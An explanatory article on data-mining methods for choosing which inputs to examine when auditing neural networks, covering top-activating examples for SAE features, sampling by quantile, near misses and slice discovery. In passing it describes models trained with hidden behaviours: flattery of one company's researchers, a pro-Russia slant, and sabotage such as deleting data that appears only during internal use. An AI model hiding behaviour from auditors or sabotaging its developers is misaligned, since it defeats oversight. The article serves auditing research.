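# Data-mining methods for choosing which inputs to examine when auditing a neural network

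## Why the choice of inputs matters in an audit

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output using millions or billions of numbers set by training. Nobody can tell what the network will do by reading those numbers. An audit is an investigation of a trained network to find behaviour or internal workings that its developers did not intend or do not know of. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) defines the narrower term "alignment audit" as a systematic investigation into whether a model pursues hidden objectives.

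An auditor learns almost everything about a network by running it on particular inputs, but there are far too many possible inputs to examine them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces accepts about 10⁴⁷ different ten-piece texts. The number of inputs the auditor can examine, called the reading budget, is likely to be in the hundreds. Data-mining methods automatically search a large collection of inputs and return a list short enough to read.

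### What an auditor does with an input

The simplest way to audit a model is to read its output. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with planted behaviours, which are deliberately trained into a model to test whether a method can find them. They then had an investigator agent, a language model that questions another model on its own, try to identify each behaviour. The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion just by chatting, since both show up in ordinary replies. Other behaviours appear only with certain inputs. One group of models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everybody else normally, so a conversation with anybody else doesn't reveal the behaviour.

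An auditor with access to the network's internals can also look at activations, the numbers that units inside the network output for a given input. A unit in an image classifier might output 9.1 for a photograph of a dog and 0.2 for a photograph of a car. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers prefer to work with features. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (a fixed weighted mix of many units) that responds to some recognisable property of the input. For example, activations might grow along one direction whenever a text concerns Texas.

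The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many thousands. For a sentence about Austin, it might turn 4,000 activations into a dozen active features, including "Texas" and "capital cities". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE's two layers. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds the matching directions together to reconstruct the original activations. The reconstruction loses a lot of information. When researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

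Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can help an auditor decide what to investigate. Some of the *AuditBench* models express scepticism whenever a user brings up specific AI legislation. In one set of runs, the auditing agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 8 of 16 when it also had a list of the features most active on 50 generic prompts, because features for AI governance and regulation stood out. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs brought little benefit across the whole set of models.

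Tracing a computation from input to output is the most laborious option. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They mapped which features influenced which, and found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". To test the map, they suppressed the Dallas features, which weakened the Texas ones, and replaced the Texas features with California ones, which made the model answer "Sacramento". A trained person can usually get the overall picture of one prompt within an hour or two, before any follow-up tests, and the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. At that rate an auditor can examine only a few inputs a day, and a badly chosen one wastes a large part of the day.

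An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, built so that similar inputs lie close together. For example, the embedding of "I forgot my password" is close to that of "I can't log in" and far from that of a pancake recipe. A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property, such as all sentences that mention a criminal record.

### Inputs chosen by hand

For a long time, tools for looking inside neural networks left the choice of input to the user. *NeuralVis* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that draws an image classifier layer by layer. An engineer can compare what two inputs do at the same layer, or switch off one of the network's pattern detectors and see how the later layers change. Ten master's students completed all their assigned tasks within an hour. But somebody has to pick the input for every view, and Zhang and colleagues wrote in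 their conclusion that "input selection counts a lot". They planned to guide engineers by labelling inputs with priorities, much as software testers rank test cases.

A small study by Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, shows how people choose inputs without such guidance. Six practitioners at a technology company each audited a commercial model for 30 minutes. Three audited a question-answering bot, and three audited a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral. One participant tested the bot on simple maths because a children's maths textbook happened to be nearby. Another asked about restaurants in Seattle, the sort of question they often typed into a search engine. The participants created 27 topics themselves, and only two overlapped. The three with the classifier had received 13 ready-made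 topics and did no open exploration.

Once participants had a hypothesis (a sentence stating a pattern, such as "the bot fails at simple arithmetic"), they chose from a narrower range of inputs. Two of them looked for arithmetic failures and did not save the tests that the bot passed. If an auditor keeps only the errors, the record doesn't show whether the bot gets one sum in ten wrong or nine in ten. Rastogi and colleagues called confirmation bias "a significant challenge", even though the tool was designed to help people explore. Six people working for half an hour each provide only weak evidence of how often this happens, but the pattern has long been known in psychology. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes the positive test strategy, the habit of checking a hypothesis on cases where it ought to hold. The review also cites an experiment in which instructions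 to look for evidence on both sides reduced the share of participants showing a closely related bias from 50% to 27.5%.

Vivid examples also distort the choice of inputs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that inspecting pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and can reinforce what the researcher already believes. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed over 300 works and judged cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They asked researchers to report how their methods perform on tasks drawn at random or chosen by an adversary. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that newer work that intervenes on a network's internals has produced hypotheses that are easier to refute by experiment. But *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) still lists cherry-picked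 cases with no attempt at falsification as a red flag for reviewers.

Careful work also has a milder version of this fault. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses "streetlight interpretability" to mean studying tasks because they are easy to define and analyse, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own case studies "undoubtedly a biased sample".

The choice of inputs also matters when the auditor is an AI. In one *AuditBench* condition, the investigator agent could read summaries of conversations that another auditing program, Petri, had held with the model. Petri's default starting instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, against 35.5% for plain chatting. Agents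 did far better with tools that automatically generated a varied set of prompts and ran them all, and the best of these tools raised the success rate to 58.0%. With the same prompting techniques but no automatic variety, the rate stayed at about 35%. I would give that comparison weight, although the gains nearly vanished on the models that were hardest to audit.

### Reading at random

The obvious way to avoid a biased choice is to draw inputs at random. If a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of the inputs in a large collection, *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the behaviour appears in 1 of 1,000 inputs and the auditor can examine 100, that chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the auditor needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 inputs, which rounds up to 2,995.

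| Behaviour appears in | Chance of seeing it in 100 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance | Hours at 1.67 inputs a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 63% | 299 | 3 |
| 1 of 1,000 | 9.5% | 2,995 | 30 |
| 1 of 10,000 | 1.0% | 29,956 | 299 |

The last column assumes that the auditor works at the pace of the practitioners in the study by Rastogi and colleagues, who were judging short texts and answers. The record of an AI agent's work on a long task takes much longer to read. The table also makes the generous assumption that the auditor recognises the behaviour at first sight. One planted behaviour in *AuditBench* is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and an auditor who saw a single slanted answer would probably dismiss it as noise. If the behaviour appears on 1 in 1,000 inputs and the auditor needs three examples to notice the pattern, a 95%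 chance of getting them requires about 6,300 inputs.

An auditor who reads 2,995 randomly chosen inputs without seeing a particular behaviour can state, with 95% confidence, that it appears in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the inputs in that collection. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post by Anthropic researchers, raises the question of whether an audit has caught everything. A random sample gives a partial answer for behaviours the auditor would recognise, but a hand-picked set gives none because nobody knows how the selection relates to the inputs left out.

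Automatic selection helps an auditor only if the ranking is related to what the auditor is looking for. *Hodoscope* (2026) introduces a tool that ranks the actions of AI agents for a human reviewer. In one of its tests, on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, 1.1% of actions were misbehaviour. Random reading should therefore reach the first case after about 91 actions (1/0.011), and the experiment also gave 91. With Hodoscope's ranking, the first case was the fourth action. Versions of the tool with parts removed needed between 62 and 149 actions, so some did worse than random reading.

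### The four choices behind every automatic method

Any method that picks inputs automatically has to settle four things, whether or not its designers discuss them.

A data-mining method needs a pool of inputs to select from, with or without the model's outputs. Hodoscope's pool consists of actions that agents have already taken. Other pools consist of benchmark questions, training documents or logged conversations.

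A data-mining method needs a numerical representation of each input so that a computer can compare inputs. This can be an embedding, a list of active features, or the model's answer. Later steps cannot recover information that the representation leaves out. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on chats had good features for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on general text usually lacked. An auditor using the SAEs trained on general text would have had trouble searching for refusals by feature.

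A data-mining method for choosing inputs needs a score, a number computed for each input to rank which ones to examine first. The score might be the activation of one unit or the model's uncertainty. In Hodoscope, it is a density gap, which measures how much more crowded the neighbourhood of an action is among one group of agents than among the others. An action that every agent takes scores low, even if it is very common.

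The last step is to use the scores to choose which inputs to read. The simplest rule is to take the 100 highest-scoring inputs, but these can easily all be the same case in slightly different words. Hodoscope combines its score with farthest-point sampling, which favours inputs far from those already chosen.

If the behaviour appears in none of the pool's inputs, then *p* is zero and so is the chance of finding it, whatever the score or budget. Räuker and colleagues note that the diversity of the dataset limits all methods that explain a unit by the inputs that excite it. The pool can lack the very inputs an audit most needs. In 2026 Anthropic described three versions of an internal model that its researchers had trained to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. The models did so during Anthropic's internal use and generally not elsewhere. A search through conversations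 with the public would most likely find no sabotage, and that result would be accurate for those conversations only. Auditors can add the missing inputs by collecting them where the behaviour occurs or by generating them.

### Three meanings of "informative"

A score stands in for somebody's idea of which inputs are informative, and people use that word for at least three different things.

An input can be informative because it shows the model's typical behavior. For example, an auditor who wants to describe how a chatbot usually handles medical questions needs ordinary questions and answers, because strange ones would be misleading.

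An input can be informative because it reveals a fault. Testers of image classifiers often select the inputs on which the model is least certain, because they expect errors to be more common there. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) notes that such inputs tend to sit near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and may not represent the range of inputs the model can receive. These inputs reveal little about how the model usually behaves, and selecting them misses any error the model makes with high confidence.

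An input can also be informative because it is likely to change the auditor's mind. One participant in the study by Rastogi and colleagues suspected the sentiment classifier of bias against Mormons and asked for sentences that showed it. Suppose the auditor gives even odds to two hypotheses: the classifier marks any mention of Mormons as negative, or it marks hostile sentences as negative whoever they are about. A hostile sentence about Mormons would be marked negative under both hypotheses, so the result doesn't change the odds. A neutral sentence about Mormons can help distinguish them. If it has an 80% chance of a negative label under the first hypothesis and a 10% chance under the second, a negative label raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 89%, and any other label lowers it to 18%.

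A neutral sentence might be typical and classified correctly, so a search for faults would pass over it. Its value to an audit depends on what the auditor already believed. Uncertainty scores and density gaps don't depend on those beliefs, so they rank the sentence the same for an auditor who has just begun as for one who has already settled the question it bears on.

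## Inputs that activate a chosen neuron or feature

The simplest way to score an input is by how strongly it activates a single neuron or sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. To find out what the neuron or feature responds to, an auditor collects the highest-scoring inputs and looks for what they have in common. Researchers have done this with image classifiers since at least 2014, and it is still a standard way to describe language model features.

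### The basic procedure

1. Run every input in the pool through the network and record each unit's activation at each token (a word or piece of a word) or, for images, at each patch.
2. For each unit, keep the *k* inputs with the highest peak activation. Recent studies use a *k* between 10 and 40.
3. Display those inputs with the active tokens or patches marked.
4. Have a person or a language model write a short description of what the marked parts share.

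This takes little compute because one pass through the network yields the activations of every unit, so a search for 100,000 features needs no more passes than a search for one. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of web text through Google's Gemma 2 9B. They then gave a second language model, known as the explainer, 40 fragments of 32 tokens for each feature and had it write the descriptions. The explainer was Llama 3.1 70B, and they put the cost at $200 per million features.

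The procedure works only if the pool contains inputs that activate the unit. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never activated on those 10 million tokens, and 30% activated at most 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the share that never activated fell to 1%. An auditor would very much like to find a feature that responds only to a rare trigger phrase, but such a feature could easily have no examples in the pool.

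Choosing inputs that activate a unit also assumes that the unit's role shows in those inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. A description based on those texts did little better than chance at predicting where the feature would be active. The feature's role is easier to see when researchers strengthen the feature and read what the model writes.

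The assumption that causes the most trouble is that the strongest examples represent all the others.

### One neuron with three meanings

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took the unmodified model and ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through it. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer outputs at a marker placed before the first word, and they treated each number as one neuron. Then they read the top sentences for randomly picked neurons, one collection at a time. Neuron 221 gave these results:

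| Collection | Sentences | What the top sentences for neuron 221 share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They open with a date and report a historical event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

The fourth collection was a random sample of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences. Anyone who looked only at the Quora questions would have labelled neuron 221 a detector of song titles, and would have had good examples to support that label.

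To find out how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held top sentences or a random draw. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random draws. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues also picked directions at random in the space of activations, and both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the sets for those directions. A clear pattern in ten top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own, since an arbitrary direction produces one just as often.

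One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that each collection covers only a narrow slice of English. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using only the sentence's 768 numbers. The collections occupy separate regions, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region for each collection.

Another explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of a direction are often neighbours, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. Where annotators had seen a pattern, the distances among the top sentences looked more like the distances between close neighbours. A measure of the overlap between these two sets of distances averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without.

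The last explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions.

The 1% of Quora sentences that lay farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. An auditor going neuron by neuron would keep reading the same odd sentences. However, leaving out the farthest 1% or even 10% did not remove the conflicting patterns.

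Some directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, though chance would produce practically none. Top-ten lists are a poor way to find these meanings because a sentence usually involves several concepts, and the ten sentences may share a concept other than the one the direction represents.

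They advise repeating the search on several datasets. This at least doubles what an auditor must read for each unit, but it is the only check described so far that would have caught the mistake about neuron 221.

This method works better on SAE features than on neurons. Paulo and colleagues gave each description to another language model and asked it to pick out which tokens in new texts activate the feature. The median score was 0.76 for SAE features, 0.62 for neurons and 0.55 for an SAE with random, untrained directions, where chance is 0.5. So a test on new texts can distinguish meaningful directions from arbitrary ones, which BERT's annotators could not do by looking for patterns. However, the new texts came from the same collection as the examples, so a high score doesn't rule out that the feature responds to a different pattern in other data.

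### Strong examples, weak examples and the description they produce

An auditor can examine the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, or a random sample of all the inputs that activate it. A third option is to sort all the activating inputs by activation, split the list into equal-sized groups (quantiles) and draw the same number from each.

Paulo and colleagues compared these rules on more than 500 features, using two main scores, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer uses a description of the feature to predict which whole texts activate it. In fuzzing, the scorer predicts whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature. The test had 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that don't.

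| Examples given to the explainer | Median detection score | Median fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random active texts | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The differences are small compared with the spread between features. With the strongest examples, the middle half of fuzzing scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.83. On a third measure, which compares embeddings of the description and the texts, the strongest examples scored highest, at 0.70, against 0.68 for quantiles and 0.66 for random active texts.

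The averages obscure a trade-off between specificity and sensitivity. Descriptions based on the strongest examples are specific, so they seldom fit a text that leaves the feature inactive. But they are less sensitive, so they miss many texts that activate it, especially those that activate it weakly. Descriptions based on the whole range catch more of these weak cases but are sometimes too broad to be useful.

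Giving the explainer examples from the whole activation range, instead of only the strongest, improved its description of one feature and worsened its description of another. For the first feature, the description based on the strongest examples was the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The description based on the whole range also included cushions, film buffs and the television character Buffy, which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For the second feature, the strongest examples led to a clear description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Examples from the whole range led to a vague description about prepositions, articles and words for possession, which scored 0.54, barely above chance.

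### A worked example with ten deciles

Suppose a feature like the one for "buffer" is active in 1,000 texts. Sorting them by activation and splitting them evenly gives ten groups of 100, or deciles. The texts below are invented.

| Decile | Activation | One text from the decile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (strongest) | 18 | "a buffer zone between the two armies" |
| 9 | 15 | "add the buffer solution to the sample" |
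| 8 | 12 | "the data waits in a memory buffer" |
| 7 | 10 | "trees buffer the house from the noise" |
| 6 | 8 | "savings are a buffer against job loss" |
| 5 | 6 | "a history buff from Ohio" |
| 4 | 5 | "film buffs queued overnight" |
| 3 | 3 | "an old episode of Buffy" |
| 2 | 2 | "she buffed the scratches out" |
| 1 (weakest) | 1 | "the rain stopped before noon" |

The top ten texts all come from the strongest 1% of active texts and would all be about buffers, so the natural description is "something that separates or protects". Choosing one text from each decile instead suggests "the word 'buffer' and other words beginning with 'buff'".

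A scorer can test both descriptions on 100 active texts, ten per decile, and 100 inactive ones. The narrow description fits the five strongest deciles, so the scorer accepts 50 active texts. If it also rejects 98 inactive texts, the score is (50 + 98) / 200 = 0.74. The broad description fits nine deciles. If the scorer accepts 90 active texts and rejects 96 inactive ones, the score is 0.93. These counts reproduce the real feature's detection scores.

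The difference matters when an auditor uses descriptions to interpret a new input. If an auditor with the narrow description saw this feature active in a conversation about Buffy, they might conclude that the model was representing some kind of protective barrier.

Taking only one text per decile can leave a reader with mostly unrelated examples. A reader can set aside one unrelated example out of ten, such as the text about rain. But if only the top three deciles had a clear pattern, seven of the ten examples would be noise, which may be what went wrong with the food feature. A single text also can't show whether its decile has a pattern. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws five examples from each of four quantiles, so that a weaker pattern has a chance to repeat.

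### Near misses

All the examples so far activate the unit. A near miss is an input that resembles them but leaves the unit inactive or almost inactive, so it shows where the pattern stops.

Inactive texts drawn at random make the test too easy. Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of a dataset, so a random inactive text will rarely contain the word a feature responds to. Paulo and colleagues point out that such a test can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in a certain context. They suggest taking counterexamples from features with similar directions.

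*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what random texts miss. A unit that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", in the sense of having experience, was described simply as "belt". This description did well when a language model rated natural texts for the concept, but badly on a measure called clarity. For this measure, a language model writes new texts from the description, and clarity is |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the probability that a written text activates the unit more strongly than a random natural one. Texts about ordinary belts don't activate this unit, so writing them provides near misses without a search.

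A near miss can also reveal an exception to a feature's apparent pattern. An expert using DECODE compared two features of Gemma 2 9B. One was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". The first feature seemed to be active on every word starting with "sta" except "state", and no list of its top examples would have shown that exception.

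These studies don't test whether showing near misses to the explainer improves its descriptions. They either use near misses only to check descriptions or leave them out. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) credit Paulo and colleagues with finding that adding inactive texts makes descriptions more sensitive and less specific, but the experiments by Paulo and colleagues compared different selections of active texts.

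### Natural examples against generated ones

An artificial input built to activate a unit as strongly as possible would be the most informative example if strong activation made examples informative. Researchers have tested this prediction on images and, more recently, on text.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked people which of two new photographs would activate a unit in an image classifier more strongly. People were right 82% of the time after studying synthetic images optimised for that unit, and 92% of the time after studying natural photographs. In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues covered part of a photograph and asked which of two positions of the cover would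 change the activation more. Accuracy was 60% without any example images, 68% with synthetic ones and about 67% with natural ones.

For text, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues trained a language model to write passages that strongly activate a given direction in Qwen3.6-27B (*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, 2026). They then gave an explainer 16 examples for each of 512 SAE features and varied how they chose the examples. The test for each feature used 20 active texts, 10 fully inactive ones and 10 near misses.

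| The 16 examples | Detection score | Active texts accepted | Inactive texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest texts from a 10-million-token corpus | 0.810 | 71% | 91% |
| Generated, the strongest of 64 | 0.680 | 38% | 99% |
| Generated, chosen for varied wording | 0.694 | 40% | 98% |
| Generated, chosen for varied activations | 0.690 | 40% | 98% |

The corpus texts did best, 0.13 ahead of the strongest generated texts. The generated texts were too similar to one another. For a feature that responds to reports of scientific findings, nearly all the generated examples said that an analysis had identified numerous known compounds, and the explainer described that template. The corpus examples covered disease genes, a cancer drug and new genetic variants, and led to a description that scored 0.88, compared with 0.62 for the generated examples. Picking the most varied 16 of the 64 generated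 texts hardly helped, perhaps because all 64 showed the same aspect of the feature. Weak activation doesn't explain the gap, because for 30% of the features the best of eight generated texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in the corpus.

The comparison somewhat favours the corpus, because the test texts also came from a corpus and the explainer saw almost twice as much text per feature in the corpus condition. All the corpus examples were top-activating, so the experiment can't show whether quantile sampling would have done better. Even with the best descriptions, the scorer accepted only 37% of the texts in the weakest band of activation.

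The result reversed for steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. A judge model read eight texts and picked the concept from ten candidates. It was right for 95.8% of the concepts with generated texts and 61.4% with the corpus texts that activated the vector most strongly. The advantage of corpus texts holds for SAE features, whose directions come from training on ordinary text, but may not hold for an arbitrary direction.

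### How much depends on the draw

Two auditors can follow the same rule and still give the explainer different examples. van der Ben and colleagues measured what difference this makes in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For each feature, they took the 100 texts that activated it most strongly and drew ten at random, five times, with a new description and score each time. They also varied the corpus, the explainer and the wording of the description.

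They summarised stability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. These are the values for detection, the most stable of their four measures overall:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The ten examples drawn | 0.18 | 0.07 |
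| The corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Drawing ten different examples from the same hundred changed individual scores far more than replacing the explainer with another company's model. Average scores barely changed, so a study that reports only averages would not show this variation. The descriptions stayed similar even when their scores differed widely.

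This affects any auditor who ranks features by score and reads the best ones first. For detection and two of the other measures, the top-ten lists from different draws overlapped about as much as random lists would, or less. With about 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average (10 × 10 / 250).

Part of this instability probably comes from the small number of test texts. Each detection score uses ten active and ten inactive texts, so a score near 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.1, which is enough to change the ranking even when the descriptions are equally good. Testing each feature on more texts would show how much of the variation comes from the examples. Until that is done, an auditor should draw examples more than once before trusting a feature's rank.

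### Which feature to look at first

The methods above all start from a chosen neuron or feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has tens or hundreds of thousands of features, so an auditor with time to examine 300 would cover 0.2% of an SAE with 131,000 features.

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help researchers find out which of 16,384 features in Gemma 2 9B have faulty descriptions, and whether the feature or the explainer caused the fault. It recommends features to inspect in three phases. At first it picks typical members of different clusters. Once a classifier has learned from the user's labels, DECODE picks the features that the classifier is least sure about. Finally, it picks those where the classifier is confident but two other classifiers disagree with it. The classifier then labels the features the user hasn't inspected.

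Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours labeling features and assigned between 138 and 168 labels, taking roughly a minute per feature in the later stages. At that pace, reading all 16,384 features would take about 273 hours.

The automatic labels were weak. Kim and colleagues measured label quality by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, gives every category equal weight, and has a maximum of 1. One of them had separately labelled 233 features with help from a language model. On these features, the experts' own labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the labels that the classifier had extended to other features scored between 0.23 and 0.29. Each expert's complete set scored between 0.37 and 0.41, hardly better than the 0.36 achieved by fixed thresholds on automatic scores with no expert. The 233 features were harder than average because the program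 is designed to recommend ambiguous ones.

The experts were better than the thresholds at catching one fault, a lack of any coherent pattern in a feature's examples. They recognised 67% to 87% of the features with this fault, while the thresholds found 10% and passed 58% as well explained. Extrapolating from the experts' labels gives an estimate that 43% to 46% of all features in the SAE have this fault. An auditor who picks features at random would therefore spend nearly half the reading time on examples with nothing in common.

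DECODE's recommendations help its classifier learn which descriptions are faulty. Auditors need a different ranking, because a feature can have an excellent description and no connection to any unintended behaviour. Searching the descriptions for words such as "deception" works only if the auditor already suspects deception, and a narrow description may omit the relevant sense. Listing the features most active on a set of prompts, as the *AuditBench* agents did, depends on choosing prompts that bring out the behaviour. Auditors can also rank features by how differently they respond to two collections of text, but they need a suitable second collection. Ranking many thousands of features by their chance of revealing something unintended is still an open problem when the auditor has no initial suspicion.

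## Groups of inputs on which the model fails

An auditor who has a pool of inputs with known right answers can start from the model's errors, without first suspecting a particular kind of failure. But there can be thousands of errors, many of them unrelated, so the full list is a poor guide to what to read. Slice discovery automatically searches for groups of inputs, called slices, on which the model has an unusually high error rate. The auditor reads a few inputs from each slice, works out what they have in common, and records that as a hypothesis about where the model fails.

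*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) describes a typical case. Models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays sometimes rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model often misses a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain, an error that can be life-threatening. X-ray collections may not record whether a drain is visible, so nobody can look up the model's accuracy for patients without one. A slice discovery method has to find these patients from the images and the model's errors.

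A slice is useful if the model is clearly less accurate inside it than outside it, and if the slice is coherent, meaning that its members share a property a person can recognise. The search uses inputs the model did not see in training, because networks usually get nearly all of their training data right.

### Spotlight

The simplest approach is to read the model's worst errors first, which are the inputs with the highest loss. Loss is the number that training is designed to reduce. For a classifier, it is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

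d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, looked at the highest-loss inputs for several models and found little structure in them. For a classifier of Amazon reviews, they were almost all labelling mistakes, such as a review that called one star too high but came with a rating of four or five. For a classifier of photographs, they included a squirrel holding a piece of pizza, with the label "pizza". An auditor who read these lists would learn more about the labels than about the model.

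Spotlight instead looks for a region where the average loss is high. It represents each input *i* by *xᵢ*, the activations in the network's last layer before the output, where similar inputs tend to lie close together. It then places a sphere with centre *μ* in that space and gives each input a weight:

*kᵢ* = max(1 − *τ*‖*xᵢ* − *μ*‖², 0)

The weight is 1 at the centre, falls with distance and reaches 0 at the edge. The number *τ* sets how quickly it falls, so a larger *τ* means a smaller sphere. With *ℓᵢ* for the loss on input *i*, the program moves and resizes the sphere to maximise the weighted average loss:

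Σᵢ *kᵢℓᵢ* / Σᵢ *kᵢ*, subject to Σᵢ *kᵢ* ≥ *S*

Without the minimum total weight *S*, the sphere would shrink until it held only the input with the highest loss. The search starts with a sphere that covers the whole dataset and gradually lets it contract. To find another region, the program reduces the loss of the inputs it has already covered and searches again.

For a classifier that guesses gender from photographs of faces, five spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The program had no labels for age, race or camera angle. On the Amazon reviews, one spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had been trained only on English. d'Eon and colleagues could not see the patterns in the review spotlights by reading them, so they listed the words that were unusually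 frequent in each. They describe their results on chest X-rays and question answering as more ambiguous.

The minimum size of a spotlight makes small groups of failures hard for Spotlight to find. d'Eon and colleagues set the minimum to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, because they saw no common theme in much smaller spotlights. For a dataset of 50,000 photographs, the 2% minimum is a total weight of 1,000. If a failure affects only 50 photographs, a spotlight that contains them must also include at least 950 others, which can easily hide the failure.

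Spotlight needs only a position and a number for each input, so an auditor could replace the loss with another score, such as a judge model's rating of how flattering a reply is, and look for the kinds of question that lead to flattery.

### Domino

Domino groups inputs by embedding, correct label and prediction together, because a high loss alone doesn't show which mistake the model made. Each group, or slice, tends to contain one kind of error, such as photographs of empty sky that the model labels "bird". For photographs, the embeddings come from CLIP, a separate model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to place images and text in the same space.

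Domino assumes that each input belongs to one of several slices, and that every slice has its own typical embeddings, right answers and predictions. It chooses the slices that make the observed data most probable, by maximising

*ℓ*(*φ*) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*Sⱼ*) · P(*zᵢ* | *Sⱼ*) · P(*yᵢ* | *Sⱼ*)^*γ* · P(*ŷᵢ* | *Sⱼ*)^*γ*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *ℓ*(*φ*) | The log-likelihood, which measures how well the slices fit the data |
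| *φ* | All the numbers that describe the slices, which the program adjusts |
| *i* | An input; the outer sum runs over all *n* inputs |
| *j* | A slice; the inner sum runs over all the slices, 25 in the experiments |
| P(*Sⱼ*) | The probability that an input belongs to slice *j* |
| P(*zᵢ* \| *Sⱼ*) | How probable the embedding *zᵢ* is in slice *j*, under a normal distribution with its own mean and spread |
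| P(*yᵢ* \| *Sⱼ*) | How common the right answer *yᵢ* is in slice *j* |
| P(*ŷᵢ* \| *Sⱼ*) | How common the model's prediction *ŷᵢ* is in slice *j* |
| *γ* | The weight on answers and predictions relative to embeddings |

The fitting uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating which slice each input belongs to and updating the description of each slice.

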